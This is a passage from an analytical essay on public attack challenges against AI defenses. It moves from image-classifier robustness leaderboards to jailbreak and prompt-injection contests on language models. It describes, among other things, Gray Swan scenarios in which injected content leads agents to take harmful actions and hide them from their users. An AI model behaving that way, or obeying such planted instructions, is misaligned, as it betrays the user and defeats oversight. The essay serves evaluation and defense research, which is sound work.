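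This delay was possible because Brown and colleagues made attackers wait until some defender had passed the warm-up. Mądry's group had supplied its own networks, so attackers could start at once. Brown and colleagues could have opened the contest with one of their own baselines or, from January 2019, asked Zhang and Li to publish TRADESv2. An attacker would probably have broken any of these quickly, but the contest would at least have collected some unrestricted attacks that later defenders could have studied and trained on.

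## What did the format show about defenders' claims?

Later attacks lowered the robustness reported by the two groups that opened challenges on CIFAR-10 by less than four percentage points. Four well-known defenses without a challenge lost between 24 and 45 points. Even so, how defenders trained and tested a model seems to matter more than whether they invited attacks on it, because at least ten other CIFAR-10 models also kept nearly all of their reported robustness, apparently without a challenge.

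### Reported and surviving accuracy

| Defense | First reported accuracy under attack | Best known figure | Points lost | Standing challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT adversarial training | 45.8% | 44.0% | 1.8 | yes |
| TRADES | 56.6% | 52.9% | 3.7 | yes |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.35% | 29.3 | no |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 24.0 | no |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 7.40% | 45.0 | no |
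| Restricting the hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% | 32.0 | no |

Croce and Hein took the reported figures for the last four from the original papers when they tested the models with AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks. The best known figures come from RobustBench's April 2026 ranking, except for TRADES, whose own leaderboard has a slightly lower figure. The two MIT figures may describe different networks trained the same way. On the challenge network itself, accuracy fell 3.0 points, from 47.04% to 44.00%.

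Published robustness figures were a poor guide to choosing a defense. Feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training had the two highest figures in the table, but both turned out to be less robust than the MIT network they were supposed to improve on.

None of the four seems to have come with an invitation to attack. Wang and Zhang (2018) planned to release the code and models for *Bilateral Adversarial Training*. The same two researchers released code and a trained CIFAR-10 network for *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019), with an email address for questions but no leaderboard. Croce and Hein could download trained networks for all six defenses, so publishing the weights did not by itself distinguish the sound claims from the others.

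### How the four claims failed

Croce and Hein also give the accuracy that each part of AutoAttack left when they ran it alone:

| Defense | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, each wrong label | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% |
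| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% |

The results of the three gradient-based attacks differ by at most half a point on the MIT network, but by about 27 points on the bilateral and feature scattering networks. A defender who tested either of those two networks only with the usual cross-entropy loss would have seen nothing wrong.

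Wang and Zhang had tested more thoroughly than that. Their training method moved each picture one step towards the most plausible wrong label. It also changed the picture's label, so that a truck might count as 50% truck, with the rest spread over the other nine classes. They wanted to make the gradient tiny, reasoning that attacks that follow it will then probably fail however many steps they take.

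That may be true of the attacks, but it doesn't show that no adversarial examples exist. Wang and Zhang leave out the prediction error that Qin and colleagues later included in their bound. Also, a loss that is flat at the picture can still rise steeply nearby.

Wang and Zhang's best network kept 59.3% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD with the CW loss, and at least 71% under attacks transferred from other networks. Because the transferred attacks were weaker than the white-box attacks, the models passed a standard check for gradient masking, and Wang and Zhang concluded that they did not suffer from it. Sixteen months later, Croce and Hein measured accuracy at roughly half the reported figure.

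The k-winners-take-all defense is designed to interfere with gradients. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposes keeping only the k largest outputs of each layer and setting the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer's outputs are 5.0, 4.1 and 4.0. The layer passes on the first two. If a slight change to the picture raises the third output to 4.2, the layer passes on the third instead of the second, and later layers suddenly receive a quite different input. The gradient computed before the switch does not reflect this jump.

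FAB did not lower this defense's accuracy at all from the 79.28% that the network scores on unaltered photographs. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, did far better. All four attacks together lowered accuracy to 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered it further to 7.40%.

The fourth defense tries to keep a network's internal representations of different classes apart. A standard attack, Auto-PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, reduced its accuracy from the reported 32.32% to 8.16%.

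### Thirteen defenses that had passed their own tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Mądry and a colleague examined whether defenders had learned from such failures to attack their own models properly. The researchers found that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defense, had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

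They picked thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, choosing only one where several relied on the same idea, and reported the results for all thirteen. Every one did worse than its paper had reported. These are five of the CIFAR-10 results, at perturbation limits that vary between papers:

| Defense | Reported accuracy | After the new attack | Main change to the attack |
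|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | estimate the slope from 20,000 small changes |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | remove steps that spoil the gradient and target each wrong label |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | take larger steps and more of them, then add a second attack |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | average over the defense's random choices |
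| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | fool one detector instead of all of them |

Breaking the ensemble defense took hardly any new ideas. Its developers had tested it with several attacks, but these were all much alike and took only ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum allowed change. Ten such steps from the original picture can only just reach that limit. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and three repetitions reduced it to 7%. A different attack, developed after the defense came out, succeeded on the remaining images.

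Some defenses added little or nothing to the method they were built on. Mixup inference ended at 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same network without it. An adversarially trained network that used k-winners-take-all was less robust than one with adversarial training alone.

One of the thirteen defenses protected speech recognition, and its developers had tried three kinds of adaptive attack. The original attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the audio, when it should always have succeeded, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake. Their corrected attack always worked, with changes only about 12% larger than those needed against an undefended system.

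The attacks on the thirteen defenses were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Before publishing, the attackers contacted the developers of every defense, and the twelve groups that replied all confirmed the results.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, explains why the defenders' own tests had failed. Good attacks are hard to design, and few reviewers can spot a bad one. Defenders also have little reason to look for a good one, because someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Carlini doubts that anyone tests badly on purpose, but thinks people rarely find time for work whose best outcome is a negative result.

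Carlini was most worried that the papers argued at length, and wrongly, that their results did not come from gradient masking. Carlini also blames reviewers for favouring defenses said to be highly accurate against every kind of attacker, since such claims are nearly always false. The MIT claim was modest by comparison. Mądry and colleagues concentrated on one kind of limit on the attacker and called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", although their paper also suggested that secure networks were within reach.

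A standing challenge changes these incentives because outsiders gain something by breaking the model. The thirteen defenses show how much that can matter, since the attackers mostly used well-known tools and Carlini says the whole project took two months, or less than five days per defense.

### Did the challenges make the difference?

The comparison in the first table is weak evidence that they did, partly because the four failed defenses were picked for having failed. Croce and Hein's full results are a fairer test, covering 28 CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation limit of 8 or just under it, including the MIT and TRADES networks. Of the other 26, ten fell more than ten points below their reported accuracy under attack, and sixteen fell less than six points below. Ten of those sixteen came closer to their reported figure than the MIT network did, and most of them used some form of adversarial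 training.

The closest match was Qin and colleagues' local linearization defense, with a reported robust accuracy of 52.81% against 52.84% under AutoAttack. Of the 49 models without random components, across all datasets and limits, it was the only one for which AutoAttack did not find a lower accuracy than the original evaluation. Qin and colleagues had used up to 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack. Defenders can therefore get an accurate figure themselves if they attack their own models thoroughly enough.

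Defenders' confidence may explain much of the challenges' good record. Mądry's group had already tested its networks heavily and found nothing alarming, so it could expect them to hold. A defender with doubts would be less likely to invite attackers. Suppose 50 of 100 defenses are sound, and defenders open challenges for five sound ones and one unsound one. Five of the six challenged defenses (83%) will survive, compared with 45 of the other 94 (48%), even though the challenges improved none of them. A challenge would still be useful to readers as a sign of the defender's confidence. But opening one takes little effort, and if reviewers began to reward challenges, less careful defenders would open them too.

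The record may also be incomplete. Researchers remember the MIT challenges because the networks withstood attacks. If attackers had broken another group's model in the first week, there might be little record of that challenge.

A model may remain unbroken because no one has seriously attacked it. RobustML, a public list of defenses and their claimed accuracy, asks outsiders to submit their own analyses. It includes the MIT network, with its claim of 46%, but none of the four failed defenses in the first table. *RobustBench*, a 2021 paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues about a later ranking, reports that outsiders did not submit evaluations to RobustML often enough to keep it current.

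This objection is weak for the MIT and TRADES networks on CIFAR-10. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers commonly tested new attacks on these models. Interest in them probably grew with each failed attempt, which made the networks a better benchmark for the next attack. The objection is stronger for the TRADES network on MNIST, which received only five outside entries.

The attackers also worked only for recognition. This favored people with a new general method, who could publish a paper and cite the leaderboard, over people willing to spend months on the peculiarities of one network. But a complete break of the MIT defense would have made its author well known in the field, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen less famous defenses without any prize. Money might have attracted more people, but those most likely to succeed were already trying.

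Attackers can make small gains by tuning their attacks to a model that never changes. By 2021, according to Croce and colleagues, the best attack on the MIT CIFAR-10 network led the second by 0.03 percentage points, and the second led the third by 0.04. They warn that some attacks may have overfitted to the MIT and TRADES networks. Overfitting makes it harder to tell which attack is best in general, but it doesn't undermine the estimate of the network's robustness, because an image that the network misclassifies within the perturbation limit counts as an error however the attacker found it.

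A proof avoids most of these doubts. Of the MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, the one that best resisted attack had a verified lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy at the challenge's limit of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures, above the best that can now be claimed for either challenge network on MNIST. The same training method has done much worse on CIFAR-10, where the version on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly.

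### RobustBench

Standing challenges also need more expert time than the field has. Carlini estimated that each of the three main conferences received 50 to 100 defense papers at its latest meeting. Tramèr and colleagues would have evaluated 78 defenses in a year at a rate of thirteen every two months.

RobustBench, which started in 2020, ranks many models under one attack, AutoAttack, whereas the MIT leaderboards ranked many attacks on one model. Defenders submit a trained model and a public paper, and the organisers run the attack. Like the challenges, RobustBench has no closing date.

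A fixed attack suits some defenses better than others, so Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model:

- models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs;
- models that make random choices while classifying a picture;
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each picture.

They argue that, without a proof, such features usually make attacks harder to run but don't make the model much more robust. They cite the sham defense from the unrestricted challenge as an example. The rule might exclude a good idea, but they preferred a reliable ranking to an open one.

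The organisers also built a warning into AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved, which is a sign of gradient masking. They added this rule because Square Attack had improved on the other attacks by more than ten points against the k-winners-take-all network. When the warning appears, the organisers try further attacks and ask others to do the same. The ranking lists the lowest accuracy from any attack next to the AutoAttack result.

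By April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking for a limit of 8 had 99 entries, including one undefended network. The best entry came from a 2024 paper that added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. It classified 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly, and its robust accuracy was 73.71%, nearly 30 points above the MIT network's. An attacker can still fool it on more than a quarter of the photographs.

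The second entry, MeanSparse, would rank first if AutoAttack were the only test. It is a small addition to an already trained network. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker might exploit. When its developers added it to the leading network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%.

But the replacement also flattens the gradient for those values, which leaves Auto-PGD with less information to follow. An adapted version of Auto-PGD avoided this problem by using a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018. It reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. On another network, MeanSparse appeared to raise accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced it to 68.94%.

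These comparisons are slightly uneven because the original networks have been tested only against the standard attack, and a better one might lower their accuracy too. Still, the apparent gain of 1.57 points on the leading network was smaller than the 2.18 points that AutoAttack had missed.

Such misses seem concentrated in unusual designs. On the 2026 list, 16 of the 99 entries have a best known figure below their AutoAttack score. The difference is at most 0.13 points for eleven of these. The other five are the two MeanSparse models, the k-winners-take-all network, a combination of two networks, and a network with a component based on differential equations. The last model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone transferred adversarial examples made on the ordinary network it was built from.

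Tramèr and colleagues had predicted that no automatic tool would be enough. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely. Croce and Hein don't really disagree, since they recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as a sufficient one.

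For the other 83 entries, the best known figure is the same as the AutoAttack score. In some cases nobody may have tried any other attack, so the problem of ignored models remains. RobustBench can also miss existing results. It still lists 53.08% as the best known figure for the TRADES network, although an attacker reached 52.92% on that network's own leaderboard in December 2020.

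## Do open invitations to attack still work for today's AI systems?

Hundreds of people now enter public contests to attack large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The results are harder to interpret than the MIT leaderboards. The MIT networks never changed, and anyone could download them after the black-box phase. The perturbation limit determined which attacks were valid, and a short script could find the errors. Developers of the leading language models, however, keep the weights private and often update the models. Users can type whatever they like, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

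### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Carlini and Tramèr had broken many of the image defenses described earlier. The four point out that after a decade of work, researchers have largely failed to solve even the simple problem of small pixel changes, and warn that the next decade may go no better.

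They discuss six kinds of problem, and most public contests focus on two of them, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material such as an email or web page, hoping that an AI agent working for someone else will read and obey it.

A successful attack on a chatbot is hard to define, partly because "harmful" is hard to judge. A classifier that calls a truck a frog has plainly made an error, but even people may struggle to tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Chatbots also have no natural equivalent of ε, the pixel limit. That limit makes sense for images because the right label depends on the original picture, so the altered one has to stay close to it. A chatbot should withhold dangerous instructions whatever the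 user types, so there is no original input to stay close to.

Attacks on language models are also harder to find automatically. An image attack can change pixels by tiny amounts, using the gradient to choose the direction. Text can only change in discrete steps, and there is no exact formula for harm to use as the loss. According to Rando and colleagues, automated searches for jailbreaks are often little better than random, and human experts still find the best attacks. For images, automated attacks beat people. This also makes defense harder, because adversarial training needs a strong automatic attack. Without one, developers train mainly on attacks they already know about, which repeats the mistake of training an image classifier only on FGSM.

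Evaluation usually uses a second language model as a judge. If a developer protects a model with a filter that resembles the judge, the judge will tend to miss the same harmful answers as the filter, and the defense will look nearly perfect. Usefulness is also hard to measure. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, like a bird-or-bicycle model that always abstains. No fixed set of test requests covers everything people ask a chatbot.

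Prompt injection avoids some of these problems. Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goal is often clear and that a program can check, for example, whether an agent sent an email it should not have.

### Objections to the argument

Some researchers would reply that the field has moved from a toy problem to the real one. Researchers could set limits for language models too, such as a maximum length for the attacker's text, but they have mostly chosen to study attackers without limits. Rando and colleagues consider such work valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formal problems, and they see little hope for the broader ones if researchers cannot make progress on these. The MIT challenges are a good model for this, though MNIST also shows a drawback of precise rules, since networks sometimes got credit on the leaderboard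 for answers that people considered wrong.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a chatbot only has to withhold certain information from everyone, while a classifier must never label a cat as guacamole but must still recognise real guacamole. Rando and colleagues answer that the same information can take many forms, so it is hard to specify what the model must never produce, or to test that it never does.

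Companies can also combine several safeguards and keep the details secret, aiming to make failures rare rather than impossible. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users. But the secrecy keeps outsiders from testing the system properly, and they warn that such secrecy has led to serious security breaches.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the best ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that this is too pessimistic. FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak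 below an estimated $14,000. Developers can evidently make attacks much more expensive, although an attacker with a better method might spend less than FAR.AI did.

### Anthropic's public test

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the model's safeguard, a pair of filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic trained the filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

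Anthropic had already tested a prototype through an invitation-only bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, because an approach that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

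Anthropic then improved the system and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

Anyone could enter the public test, which ran from 3 to 10 February. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one after another. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

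The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four entrants passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged one of the jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid both prizes and also rewarded the other two entrants, for a total of $55,000.

Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly 11 hours per person. Its chart shows that all 339 passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who tried and failed.

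The 4.4% figure was a poor guide to this result because it was an average over attacks written in advance, whereas the participants could study the replies and adapt. Anthropic argues that the test was easier than a real attack because the grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because the company left the filters unchanged all week, when it could normally have responded to what it saw. The fixed filters also made the test more like the MIT challenges, since every participant faced the same target.

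### The Gray Swan Arena

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests on a website called the Arena. One contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), offered cash for making AI agents break their rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Entrants with widely varying experience attacked 13 models through a web page that hid the models' names.

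The contest had 41 scenarios in which an agent used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In each, the participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. Usually the participant also had to get the agent to hide the action from its user in its final reply. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

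A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. An attack had to score above 7 on each to pass. Dziemian and colleagues used both checks in 32 scenarios, only the program in seven, and only the language model in two.

The 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

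These rates are not comparable to robust accuracy, which counts an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it. The closest equivalent would be the share of scenarios in which nobody broke a given model. Data from Dziemian and colleagues allow a rough estimate. For a later benchmark, they kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679 and an average of seven per combination. But 13 models and 41 scenarios make 533 combinations, which would average only five attacks each, so the average of seven probably leaves out combinations that nobody broke. If so, participants broke about 380 of the 533, or roughly 70%, even though only 3.2% of their attempts succeeded.

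In the Arena, successes rose steadily with the number of attempts for every model, whereas the MIT scores fell sharply on the first day and then levelled off. This is partly because the MIT script counted each broken image once, while the Arena counted every successful text that was not an exact duplicate, so a participant could reword a working attack and score again.

Gray Swan has kept the contest going with new scenarios and newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and a three-week public bug bounty with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Regular rounds keep the results current, but no model stays in place for years while attackers build on each other's work.

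### Comparison with the 2018 plan

| | Bird or bicycle (planned) | Anthropic | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | weights and code | chat only | web page only |
| Judging | at least three people per picture | a language model | a program, a language model or both |
| Prize money | amount never set, half for defenders | $55,000 for attackers | $40,000 for attackers |
| Duration | no closing date | 7 days | 3 weeks |
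| Attackers | none | 339 | 464 |

Both of the newer contests recruited attackers, and Gray Swan has done so repeatedly. The 2018 bird-or-bicycle contest had none, but the comparison is a little unfair because that contest never opened to attackers, and typing a message is much easier than writing code that attacks a neural network. Still, the newer organisers avoided the delay that held up the 2018 contest by supplying the models themselves, and they offered definite sums and a deadline.

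The newer contests paid only attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes another one, in which competitors attacked ten models and five defenses for seven main prizes worth $14,600 in total. The organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and a competitor could take that prize from the current holder by finding a shorter one. This gave competitors a reason to keep improving their attacks after a challenge was first broken, as the MIT leaderboards had.

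Short contests can make a system look more robust than it is. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have reported that nobody passed all eight levels. A contest run through a web page also tests only what attackers can do without the model's weights. Attackers did far better against the MIT CIFAR-10 network once they had its weights.

Automated judging was fast enough for hundreds of thousands of attempts, which three human judges per attempt could not have handled, but it made mistakes. Anthropic's grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. The company checked the affected entries of the two people who had stopped one level short of the end.

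The newer contests also publish less than the 2018 organisers had planned to. Gray Swan released 95 attacks on one open model, chosen because they did not work on any closed model. It gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave government institutes in Britain and the United States the full collection. Withholding attacks makes sense when they might work on a product in daily use, but it leaves independent researchers with less to build on.

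### Can AI agents do the attacking?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can break published image defenses without human help. The team searched 612,495 papers for defenses with public code and found 211 that were suitable and sufficiently different from one another. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 more from a self-study course, whose makers had rewritten known defenses to be short and easy to read.

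The agent receives the defense's code, the perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images that stay within the limit. The limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are the same as in the MIT challenges. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

By this rule, the MIT CIFAR-10 network would narrowly withstand every known attack. Its lowest published accuracy under attack is 44.00%, just above 43.65%, which is half its accuracy of roughly 87.3% on unaltered photographs. Some of the 51 defenses may hold up equally well, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100%.

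General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works in four steps, and the best model on the real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed them as follows:

| Step | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute gradients | 22 |
| Attack with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 11 |

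The same model that broke 11 of the 51 real defenses (about 21%) broke 13 of the 24 course defenses (54%). The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the course defenses (75%) but only about 13% of the real ones. The agents struggled most with messy or outdated code. None broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version lacked. They also never found a proper way around masked gradients.

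Some of the defenses already had published breaks, which the models might have seen in training. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report in the July 2025 conference version that the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the course defenses. A combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. No 2026 scores seem to have appeared, and *Claudini* (2026), a paper on using language models to write attack algorithms, still cites the original 21% and 75%.

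We can infer little from the published scores about what agents can do now, because Opus 4 is several generations old and newer models are much better at tasks like running unfamiliar code, where the first agents most often failed. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent that can do this should have much less trouble with an old programming library than the first agents did.

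### What cheap attackers would change

The first agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Carlini's 2020 estimate for one round of the three main conferences ran up to 300 defenses, which an agent could attack for about $1,100 at the higher price. A leaderboard would no longer have to wait for a volunteer to attack each model.

RobustBench already tests every model it accepts with a fixed attack. An agent could write a new attack for each defense, including the unusual designs that RobustBench excludes. It could also try the long runs and careful tuning that produced most of the later gains on the MIT leaderboards. Volunteers could then concentrate on attacks that need a new idea.

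Failed attacks would also become more useful. The MIT group listed few of them, but a leaderboard could publish the full log of every automated attempt, as *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* does for the early AutoAdvExBench runs. Readers would need those logs to interpret a good score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to break 40 real defenses, and on half of them it got stuck at the first step, before it had attacked anything. If a leaderboard reported only final accuracy, defenders could score well by publishing code that is hard to run.

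In a contest like bird-or-bicycle, AI agents could search for mistakes around the clock, and people would only have to judge the few pictures that fooled the model. Fewer defenses would last 90 days without being broken, but lasting that long would be much stronger evidence of robustness than it would have been in 2018.

Language models would benefit less, because a program cannot confirm that an answer is harmful as reliably as it can confirm that a label is wrong. An agent that makes hundreds of thousands of attempts will find errors in the judging program as well as in the model. If that program wrongly accepted one harmless answer in 1,000, 300,000 failed attempts would produce about 300 false breaks, which people would have to check.
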